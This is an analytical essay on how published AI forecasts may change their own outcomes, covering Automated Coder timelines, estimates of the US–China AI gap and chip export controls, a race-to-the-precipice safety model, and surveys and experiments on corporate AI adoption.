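In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project said it would now base its dates on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Its documentation had implied that earlier forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed there would be no such delays. They decided that a date that assumed no such delays would be more informative than a guess at how likely each one was.

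This makes the dates conditional forecasts, and it leaves out any influence readers have by slowing AI down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated programmer has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody publishes a forecast. Publication attracts money, which adds two percentage points, and leads to new rules, which subtract five. Net dependence is then −3 points and gross dependence is 7. If the forecast assumes that nobody will slow AI down, it excludes the effect of the rules, and both figures become 2 points. The forecast then looks self-fulfilling, even though publishing it actually made the event less likely.

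The condition still allows for everything readers do to speed AI up. Investors can pay for more computing power, for example, and its growth is an input to the project's model. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, said that the model's inputs dated from December and that he had since come to expect more capital spending. A forecast that encourages such spending could therefore make the predicted date earlier in its next edition.

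The condition also makes the forecast harder to check. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, so AI was already progressing slightly more slowly than was technically feasible. If the project's dates pass without the predicted systems, outsiders will have to work out how much of the delay was due to caution and how much to a bad forecast.

The update concentrates on an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. The simplest of its models uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. If the uplift is *u* today and the amount above 1 doubles every *d* months, the time until it reaches a threshold *U* is

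*t* = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the threshold in the spring or summer of 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in a study it thought was biased downwards, reaching the threshold would take about 33 months. The forecast also relies partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimate their own speed-up. Employees who have read that automation is imminent may give higher estimates, which would make the predicted date in the next forecast earlier.

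The update's fuller model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Halstead thought that was too confident and lowered it to 60%. The table compares these dates with later ones. The figures from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, come from *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, and the survey medians come from Sarma and colleagues.

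| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates in the simple model | Automated Coder, with no slowdown | about mid-2028 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder, with no slowdown | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Samotsvety | AGI | about 28% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 |
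| AI researchers, 2023 | full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |

Much of the spread in the table arises because the forecasts are about different events. An Automated Coder could arrive years before an AI that does everything, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 put 69 years between two milestones that sound almost the same. Readers who confuse these events may act on the date for the wrong one.

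### The reading on the yardstick

The table below applies the four factors to *Situational Awareness* and its claim that AGI could arrive by the end of 2027.

| Audience | Reach | Shift in belief | Recorded action | Leverage by 2027 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | high among those interested in AI | large for a few | some of the $1.79 billion raised by the fund | low, mostly existing shares | slightly positive |
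| Laboratory staff | high | small | none | high | close to zero |
| Officials | unknown, some in Washington | unknown | none about AGI | high in either direction | unknown sign |
| The public | low | small, judging by the experiment | none | low | close to zero |

Net dependence is therefore probably positive but close to zero, and gross dependence is small unless officials reacted in ways nobody has reported. The evidence that *Situational Awareness* moved some money is a record with a date, but the claim that the money affected AI itself rests on argument alone. Readers of *AI 2027*, published ten months later, had even less time to act. We don't know whether its net dependence is positive or negative, because the scenario could encourage either a race or a slowdown.

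Timelines that run into the 2030s leave time for new factories, laws and careers, so their gross dependence on readers could be large. Its sign depends mainly on what officials do, and officials are the audience we know least about. One law whose sponsors cited an early AGI date as their reason would be better evidence of how officials respond than all the reports of essays circulating in Washington.

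## Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI

American officials often mention China's progress in AI when they explain their decisions, but nobody has traced an American law to a forecast that AGI will arrive soon. An estimate of how far China is behind describes the present, and readers turn it into a forecast when they assume that the gap will last. They may then tighten or relax chip controls or spend more on research, any of which can change the gap.

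Most recent estimates put China's best models between two and ten months behind America's. People who want opposite policies cite the same short gap, so the estimates depend heavily on how readers respond to them, but we don't know which direction those responses push overall.

### What the estimates measure

The table uses figures from Epoch AI and from CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. It also uses *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the annual AI Index from Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI. *Open-weight* models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

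| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on many benchmarks, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | open-weight and closed models on many benchmarks, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on CAISI's tests | about 8 months |
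| CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | the same model on tests that DeepSeek reported | about 2 months |
| Stanford HAI | best Chinese and American models, March 2026 | 2.7% |

Epoch's two figures cover different periods and different groups of models. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies release some too, and Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through an online service. The four-month figure therefore does not estimate the gap between the countries.

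The choice of tests explains why DeepSeek V4 Pro can look either two or eight months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and two of them were not public. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's private programming test, they scored 44% and 78%. Overall, CAISI rated GPT-5.5 460 points higher, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

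SPAR (2026), a small research project, found that the scores AI laboratories reported for their own models were on average five percentage points higher than independent scores, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories. It also found that the gap between the countries varied almost fivefold depending on the metric.

Stanford HAI says the gap has "effectively closed", but its 2.7% figure measures a lead in ratings rather than time. The ratings come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes. Stanford HAI reports a rating of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, enough to win roughly 56% of votes. The percentage means little because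 these ratings have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted votes would stay the same, but the percentage lead would shrink to 1.6%.

The change over time is more informative. Fortune (2026) reports that the best American model led by more than 300 points in May 2023, which corresponds to winning about 85% of votes. The gap in voters' preferences has clearly narrowed since then, though people judging short conversations may miss differences that matter in long or difficult tasks.

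AISI tested only cyber skills, and the gap it found depended on the task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models released four months earlier, but in a simulated attack on a company network it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. In October 2026, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills.

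Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made the most dramatic claim. It reported that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, had caught up with models that led the field only weeks earlier. Kimi K3 also beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of front-end coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test with 41 software vulnerabilities, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

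Release dates can also make a gap look smaller than it is. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out only seven days before Kimi K3. If OpenAI had held its model back for a month, Kimi K3 would have been compared with an older model and looked stronger without being any better.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how long catching up will take. Epoch AI's average gap of four months equaled 8 points on its index, which it compares with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. The best scores rise in jumps, so points and months don't convert at a fixed rate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes a related distinction between the time since a closed model reached the same score and the current gap in scores. On another index, GLM-5.2 scored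 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 reached it, the best closed model scored 60.

Public figures can choose from many estimates of the gap. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said that Chinese models were three to six months behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. PolitiFact quotes estimates of six months from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and 6 to 18 months from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, said in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then revised this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China, and Nolan (2025) points out that Huang may have a vested interest.

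### Why both sides cite a small gap

Suppose China is seven months behind. A supporter of chip controls can argue that such a short lead is fragile, so the United States should tighten the controls. An opponent can argue that China has come this close despite years of controls, so they have failed and only cost American companies sales.

Their underlying disagreement is about how large the gap would have been without the controls. The controls have added seven months to the gap if China would otherwise have drawn level, and nothing if it would have been seven months behind anyway. No estimate in the table can resolve this, because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to chips.

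Some evidence suggests that a shortage of chips slows Chinese companies down. In testimony to a House committee, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, attributed the shortage to export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company that can't afford more chips gains little from permission to buy them, so some of the gap would probably remain without export controls.

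The gap can also shrink for reasons that have little bearing on whether the controls work in principle. Axios reports that smugglers have supplied Chinese companies with restricted Nvidia chips, which is an argument for better enforcement. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and others of *distillation*, in this case training their own models on millions of exchanges with American ones. If that is true, those companies could catch up with fewer chips, but only while there are stronger models to copy.

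### Decisions from 2022 to 2026

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, before any of the estimates above existed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the controls to fears about where China was heading. The Chinese government had set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2021 an American commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. China's models were still far behind then, so the original controls weren't a response to a small measured gap.

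In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The commission assumed that China was racing for the same goal, but Transformer found little sign of this. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state programme of that kind would require.

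DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks said that R1 showed Trump had been right, because the order had held American companies back. R1 can't explain a decision made the same day, so here an official was using Chinese progress to defend a policy he already supported. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's progress made export controls more important. Nvidia had designed the H800 chip to comply with the 2022 export rules and could sell it to China until Washington tightened them a year later. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s, so R1 was a poor test of the stricter controls.

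In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. According to Transformer, Sacks had argued for such sales on the grounds that Chinese AI should run on American chips, because otherwise China would have more incentive to make its own. By then the administration had described the gap between American and Chinese models as only a few months, and officials worried about that gap could have decided to block the sales instead.

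When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios described a similar dilemma over safety rules. Tougher rules might slow American companies just as China sped up, while looser ones could let them release something dangerous. Washington could also restrict Chinese models, which would protect American companies at home but might let Chinese rivals win customers abroad.

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks about advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A small gap arguably makes talks more useful, because neither country can count on leading long enough to impose its own terms. There is no record that the estimates led to the talks.

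### China's own chips

Chip controls could widen the gap for some years and narrow it later, if they push China to build an industry that no longer needs American suppliers. China was trying to rely less on foreign chips well before 2022, but the controls made this more urgent. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion).

China is further behind in chips than in models. According to TrendForce, the White House clarified that Sacks's estimate of three to six months referred to models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese chips are catching up in their specifications, but that their software is unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, and to use domestic chips at a disadvantage when they can't get Western ones.

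Sacks supports selling chips to China because he assumes it will put less effort into making its own if it can buy American ones. In 2025, however, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the United States allowed them to buy. If the Chinese government wants domestic chips regardless of American policy, relaxing the controls gives China more computing power now without slowing its chip industry much.

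### Companies that promote the race

Transformer documents how American companies have used the idea of a race with China to ask for money and lighter regulation. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly warned intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

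Companies with different interests draw different conclusions. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which sells chips, calls them misguided. Having an interest doesn't make either company wrong, and some of the people involved would probably believe the United States and China are in a race even if they gained nothing from it.

The record is strong evidence that companies used the story, but weaker evidence that the story changed decisions. Scale AI, whose chief executive warned Congress about Chinese military spending on AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, but the Pentagon might have bought its services anyway. Transformer and the article's author also have a stake in the dispute. The author co-wrote the research behind the article, and the article discloses that Transformer's main funder has supported some of the organisations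 that shaped the Biden-era policy.

American talk of a race may also influence China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told her that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If the people who argue for guardrails lose influence there, American belief in a race could help to start one.

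### A model of a race with a known gap

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how the size of a lead affects safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

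A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of *enmity*. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore overtakes if

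*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader does best by choosing the highest safety level at which the follower won't overtake it, which is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much this can matter. Suppose full precautions would delay an AI by a year and *e* is 0.8 (both figures are invented). A lead of eight months gives Δ = 8/12, or 0.67, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.83 and the chance of disaster is 17%. A lead of two months gives a safety of 0.21 and a 79% chance of disaster. If the real lead is eight months but both teams believe it is two, the leader still cuts its safety to 0.21, unnecessarily raising the chance of disaster from 17% to 79%.

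Better relations have the same effect as a longer lead. With a lead of two months, lowering hostility (*e*) from 0.8 to 0.2 would raise the leader's safety from 0.21 to 0.83. In this model, talks that reduce hostility could prevent a disaster without changing the gap.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They concluded that more information increases the danger. We calculated the average chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

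| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| only their own | 67% | 56% |
| everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but with moderate enmity, knowing both the rival's capability and one's own is less dangerous than knowing only one's own. A team can be careful if it knows it has a long lead, but it cuts corners if it discovers that the race is close. Publishing an accurate estimate can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the gap. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites later work on this problem, including a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on how uncertainty and information affect international technology races.

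The model assumes that only one team can win and that precautions only slow a team down. In practice, precautions may also help a company sell more by making its product reliable. The model also leaves out regulators, who could force both teams to be careful. AI 2027's race ending relies on similar reasoning, since its fictional American company presses ahead partly because a Chinese rival is close behind.

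### An online race between pairs of people

Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people take more risks when they fall behind. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, far more than the 0.6 to 2.4 available in each round.

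Each unsafe choice raised a player's risk of losing the whole payoff, but the risk applied only to players who won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing the payoff.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. People in the 60% and 90% groups made unsafe choices about equally often, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their behaviour. The findings about the race come from later, exploratory analysis. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of making an unsafe choice in the next round were about 80% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe rather than safe.

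The effect of falling behind was less certain. After a round in which both players chose safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development when level would have about a 57% chance when one step behind. This result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that falling behind slightly lowered the odds of another unsafe choice. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title implies.

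The game also differs from a race between countries because an unsafe choice could hurt only the player who made it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The researchers didn't vary what players knew about the gap, so the experiment can't show whether publishing an estimate makes people less careful. It modestly supports the idea that people respond to their rivals, with stronger evidence that they respond to a rival's unsafe choice than to falling behind.

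### The missile gap

The American government has acted on a badly wrong estimate of a rival's progress before. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. President Eisenhower sped up American missile programmes, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 election campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped analysts lower the official estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the United States was in fact ahead.

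The correction did not reverse the policy. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more money to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet Union built up its own force later in the decade. The original forecast would have been wrong even if nobody had read it, because the Soviet Union was building so few missiles. But it helped start the American build-up, though Kennedy had other reasons to want more missiles, including making them harder to destroy in a surprise attack.

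Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI are relatively easy to check because anyone can test a model once it is public. Unreleased models and stocks of smuggled chips are harder to count, and estimates of them are the most likely to be seriously wrong.

### How far readers can move the gap

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a widely read forecast says Chinese models will be six months behind American ones in three years, and that without the forecast they would have been eight months behind. Some officials respond by tightening chip controls, which widens the gap by two months, while others approve more chip sales, which narrows it by 1.5. American laboratories work faster and add a month, and Chinese investment in chips removes a month. The gap ends up at 8.5 months. Net dependence is −0.5 months, because the outcome moved half a month away from the forecast. Gross dependence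 is 5.5 months, the sum of the four effects regardless of direction.

These estimates have an unusually wide reach. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, according to its parent agency, NIST, so the government has ordered some of the figures for its own use. The estimates probably change beliefs less, since people on each side can interpret a new number as support for the policy they already prefer, as Sacks did with R1.

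Readers of a forecast can change the gap more over several years than within one. Within a year, Chinese companies will train mostly on chips they already have or are about to receive, so net dependence is probably close to zero, although a large sale of H200s could affect the gap sooner than a new fab could. Over three to five years, decisions about exports and Chinese chip production could widen or narrow the gap by months. Gross dependence over that period is large, probably larger than for AGI timelines, because officials control the sale of a product that both countries need.

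Even over that longer period, it is unclear whether forecasting a small gap makes one more or less likely. Dated records show officials and companies citing China's progress, but they don't show that any particular estimate changed a decision, and there are only arguments about how those decisions affect the gap. A forecast of a small gap is self-defeating if the main response is tighter controls and they work. It is self-fulfilling if the main response is to sell China more chips, or if controls help China build a strong chip industry.

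## Forecasts of AI adoption by companies

A company's managers decide whether it uses AI, so a forecast that most companies will soon use AI could come true because managers believe it and buy AI tools. Experiments in Europe support part of this idea, since companies that learned how many of their rivals had invested in AI planned to spend more on it themselves. There is much less evidence that a forecast can make the spending profitable.

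### From a forecast to an adoption rate

Suppose a consultancy forecasts that half of all insurers will use AI agents within two years. An insurer's board reads the forecast, asks what the company is doing about agents and approves a budget. The chief executive sets a target, managers tell their staff to use the new tools, and a year later somebody at the company ticks "yes" in a survey about agent use. The consultancy publishes the survey results with a higher forecast, which another board reads. The forecast's effect can weaken at every step. The board may not believe it, staff may ignore the tools, and a "yes" in the survey may mean only that a few employees use a chatbot.

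In late 2025, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues added an experiment to a European Central Bank survey (*Innovation without borders?*). They asked 3,316 firms in 12 countries what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both at home and in Germany, France and Italy, then showed a random half of them the true figures. On average, firms had underestimated investment by domestic competitors by 14 percentage points. Seeing the figures raised their forecasts of those competitors' future investment by only 4.3 points, because they gave the new information about a third of the weight. Firms that saw the figures planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% in the control group.

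Firms that plan to adopt AI may not buy it, and the firms that reported these plans had seen statistics about the recent past rather than a forecast. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff came closer to measuring behaviour by following German firms for a year. He gave randomly chosen firms information about AI's documented productivity gains and about adoption in their industry. Informed firms were more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. This supports giving more weight to readers with more power to act when measuring a forecast's reach.

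### Rivals, suppliers and promises

Fear of falling behind is the best-supported mechanism. Baumann and colleagues estimated that when a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic competitors to invest in AI, it raised AI's share of its own planned investment by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign competitors had no significant effect. The response to domestic competitors was stronger in less concentrated markets, as one would expect if firms feared losing customers. Firms may also have learned from similar companies that AI was worth buying.

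In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms and found no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, though they could not rule out a modest one. For robots, however, each extra percentage point of expected adoption among competitors raised a firm's own probability of adopting by about 0.7 points. Such reactions can build on one another. If robot adoption in an industry rose by one point and every firm noticed, imitation would add 0.7 points, then 0.49, and so on, bringing the total increase to 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points. In practice the effect would be much weaker, because firms notice little of what their competitors do. The Italian firms had underestimated their competitors' use of advanced technology by almost 25 points.

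A forecast that many companies will buy AI systems could also improve those systems before the companies buy them. Software companies have more reason to connect their programs to AI systems if they expect many customers to want the connection, and consultants have more reason to learn how to install the systems. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard published in 2024 for linking AI models to other software, becomes more useful with every program that supports it. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it for AI, and in the short run extra customers also compete for a limited supply of chips.

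The third mechanism comes from the *sociology of expectations*, the study of how promises about technology affect the people who develop and pay for it. In his 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, Harro van Lente described how a promise turns into a requirement. Once a sponsor accepts engineers' promise that a technology will do something and pays for the work, the engineers have to deliver and the sponsor has to justify the spending. Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente's 2006 review, *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*, describes how shared expectations attract investment and co-ordinate people who might otherwise work separately. It also discusses the finding that people at some distance from the research are often more confident about it than the researchers themselves, which could apply to boards that buy AI for their staff. Most of this literature consists of case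 studies, which show how promises organised people's work but not how much of that work would have happened without them.

Some companies have responded to the promise of AI by requiring their staff to use it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shopify told all its staff it expected them to use AI effectively, and that Coinbase fired engineers for not adopting AI coding tools.

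### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known theory of technological expectations is the *hype cycle*, a five-stage curve that the research firm Gartner has published since 1995. An invention attracts attention (the "innovation trigger"), excitement rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", and disappointing results bring a "trough of disillusionment". Companies then learn what the technology is good for (the "slope of enlightenment"), and the technology reaches a "plateau of productivity". Gartner places each technology on the curve and estimates how many years it needs to reach the plateau. In 2025 it put AI agents at the peak and generative AI on the way down to the trough.

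Studies give the hype cycle only weak support. Dedehayir and Steinert's 2016 review, *The hype cycle model*, found inconsistent evidence and many technologies that did not follow the pattern. In 2013, Van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and found that the waves of excitement had quite different shapes. In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful had moved through the cycle roughly as expected, and more than 50 had each appeared in only one year's chart. Expectations often rise too high and then fall, but the curve is a poor guide to when this will happen or whether a particular technology will recover.

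A company that believes in Gartner's hype cycle might wait to buy AI until the trough, when expectations are low, which would make the trough deeper. But the chart has no units for expectations, so nobody can check whether publishing it changed them.

### Optimistic and discouraging forecasts

In 2017 the consultancy PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy in 2030, making it as much as 14% larger. About $6.6 trillion would come from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumers buying more and better products. An insurer could not tell from this total whether it would profit from a chatbot, and there is no record of a company that bought AI because of the estimate.

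An experiment suggests that such optimism has little effect on managers. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three short videos. The first summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, including reports by Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. The second was about AI displacing workers, and the third, for the control group, gave neutral facts about AI companies. The productivity video had no significant average effect on managers' plans to adopt AI or argue for it, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. More than 70% of the managers already felt positive about AI, so most had probably heard similar claims before. The video did make managers who were less familiar with AI more willing to argue for it.

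The video about job losses reduced managers' plans to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average. A forecast that AI will soon do much of the staff's work may discourage the managers who would have to introduce it, even if it excites the board.

Some forecasts are meant to discourage readers. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025) reports that Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine, and accused many others of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and assistants as agents. Gartner also expected that by 2028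 agents would make at least 15% of daily work decisions and be part of about a third of business software, according to National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027*. Both forecasts could come true if many projects fail but the rest are widely adopted.

Readers' reactions to the forecast could raise or lower the cancellation rate. Suppose companies would start 100 projects and cancel 45 of them if nobody had published the warning. If the warning persuades them not to start 20 weak projects, 15 of which they would later have cancelled, they cancel 30 of the remaining 80, or 37.5%. The forecast has then prevented the outcome it predicted. But if nervous managers also cancel ten projects that would have worked, the rate rises to 50%. Spending falls in both cases, so the forecast's effect on spending can be clear even if its effect on the cancellation rate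 is not.

The most famous discouraging figure came a month later, from MIT's Project NANDA, which works on networks of AI agents. Its report, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, despite investing $30 billion to $40 billion. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quoted a different version, that 5% of integrated pilots were extracting "millions in value" while most had no measurable effect on profit. Press coverage shortened this to "95% of pilots are failing". The three claims differ, because a pilot that saves $200,000 has a return without producing millions, and an organisation with no return may never have run a pilot.

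The 5% comes from the report's figures for custom and specialised tools. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into production. On those numbers, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. Nearly 40% of organisations had deployed general tools such as ChatGPT. According to the report, these helped individuals but did little for profit.

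The sample was also small. According to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*, the researchers examined 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. Five per cent of 52 organisations is fewer than three. People at conferences are not a random sample of business. Many companies also don't measure what a single tool adds to profit, so "no measurable return" can mean that nobody measured it. Critics objected to the sample and the narrow definition of success. The report does support the weaker claim that many companies had tried generative AI by mid-2025 and few could point to a large financial gain.

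Neither kind of forecast has visibly changed spending. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed companies in June and July 2025, around when the discouraging reports came out, and again in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of large organisations scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% between the surveys, and that 60% of respondents expected to invest more in AI over the next year. Companies evidently kept buying agents, but they might have bought more without the warnings.

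### What counts as adoption

A forecast that "most companies will use AI" may already have come true or may be years from doing so, depending on which survey is used to check it. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American firms about AI every two weeks. In October 2025, 10% of them said they used it in "the production of goods and services", according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026). In November the Bureau began asking whether firms used AI in any business function. From December to May, between 17% and 20% said they did, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Most of the increase probably came from the change in the question.

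*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data, also weights firms by their number of employees, so a firm with 10,000 employees counts for far more than a shop with five. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, adds a survey of individuals, who may use AI at work whether or not their employer considers itself an AI user.

| What is counted | Share | Source |
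|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services, October 2025 | 10% | Census survey, old question |
| US firms using AI in any business function, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | about 41% | Allen |
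| Respondents whose organisations regularly use AI, mid-2026 | nearly 90% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Respondents at large organisations that are scaling up agents | 40% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Respondents who credit AI with any effect on operating profit | 37% | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and "significant" value | about 6% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

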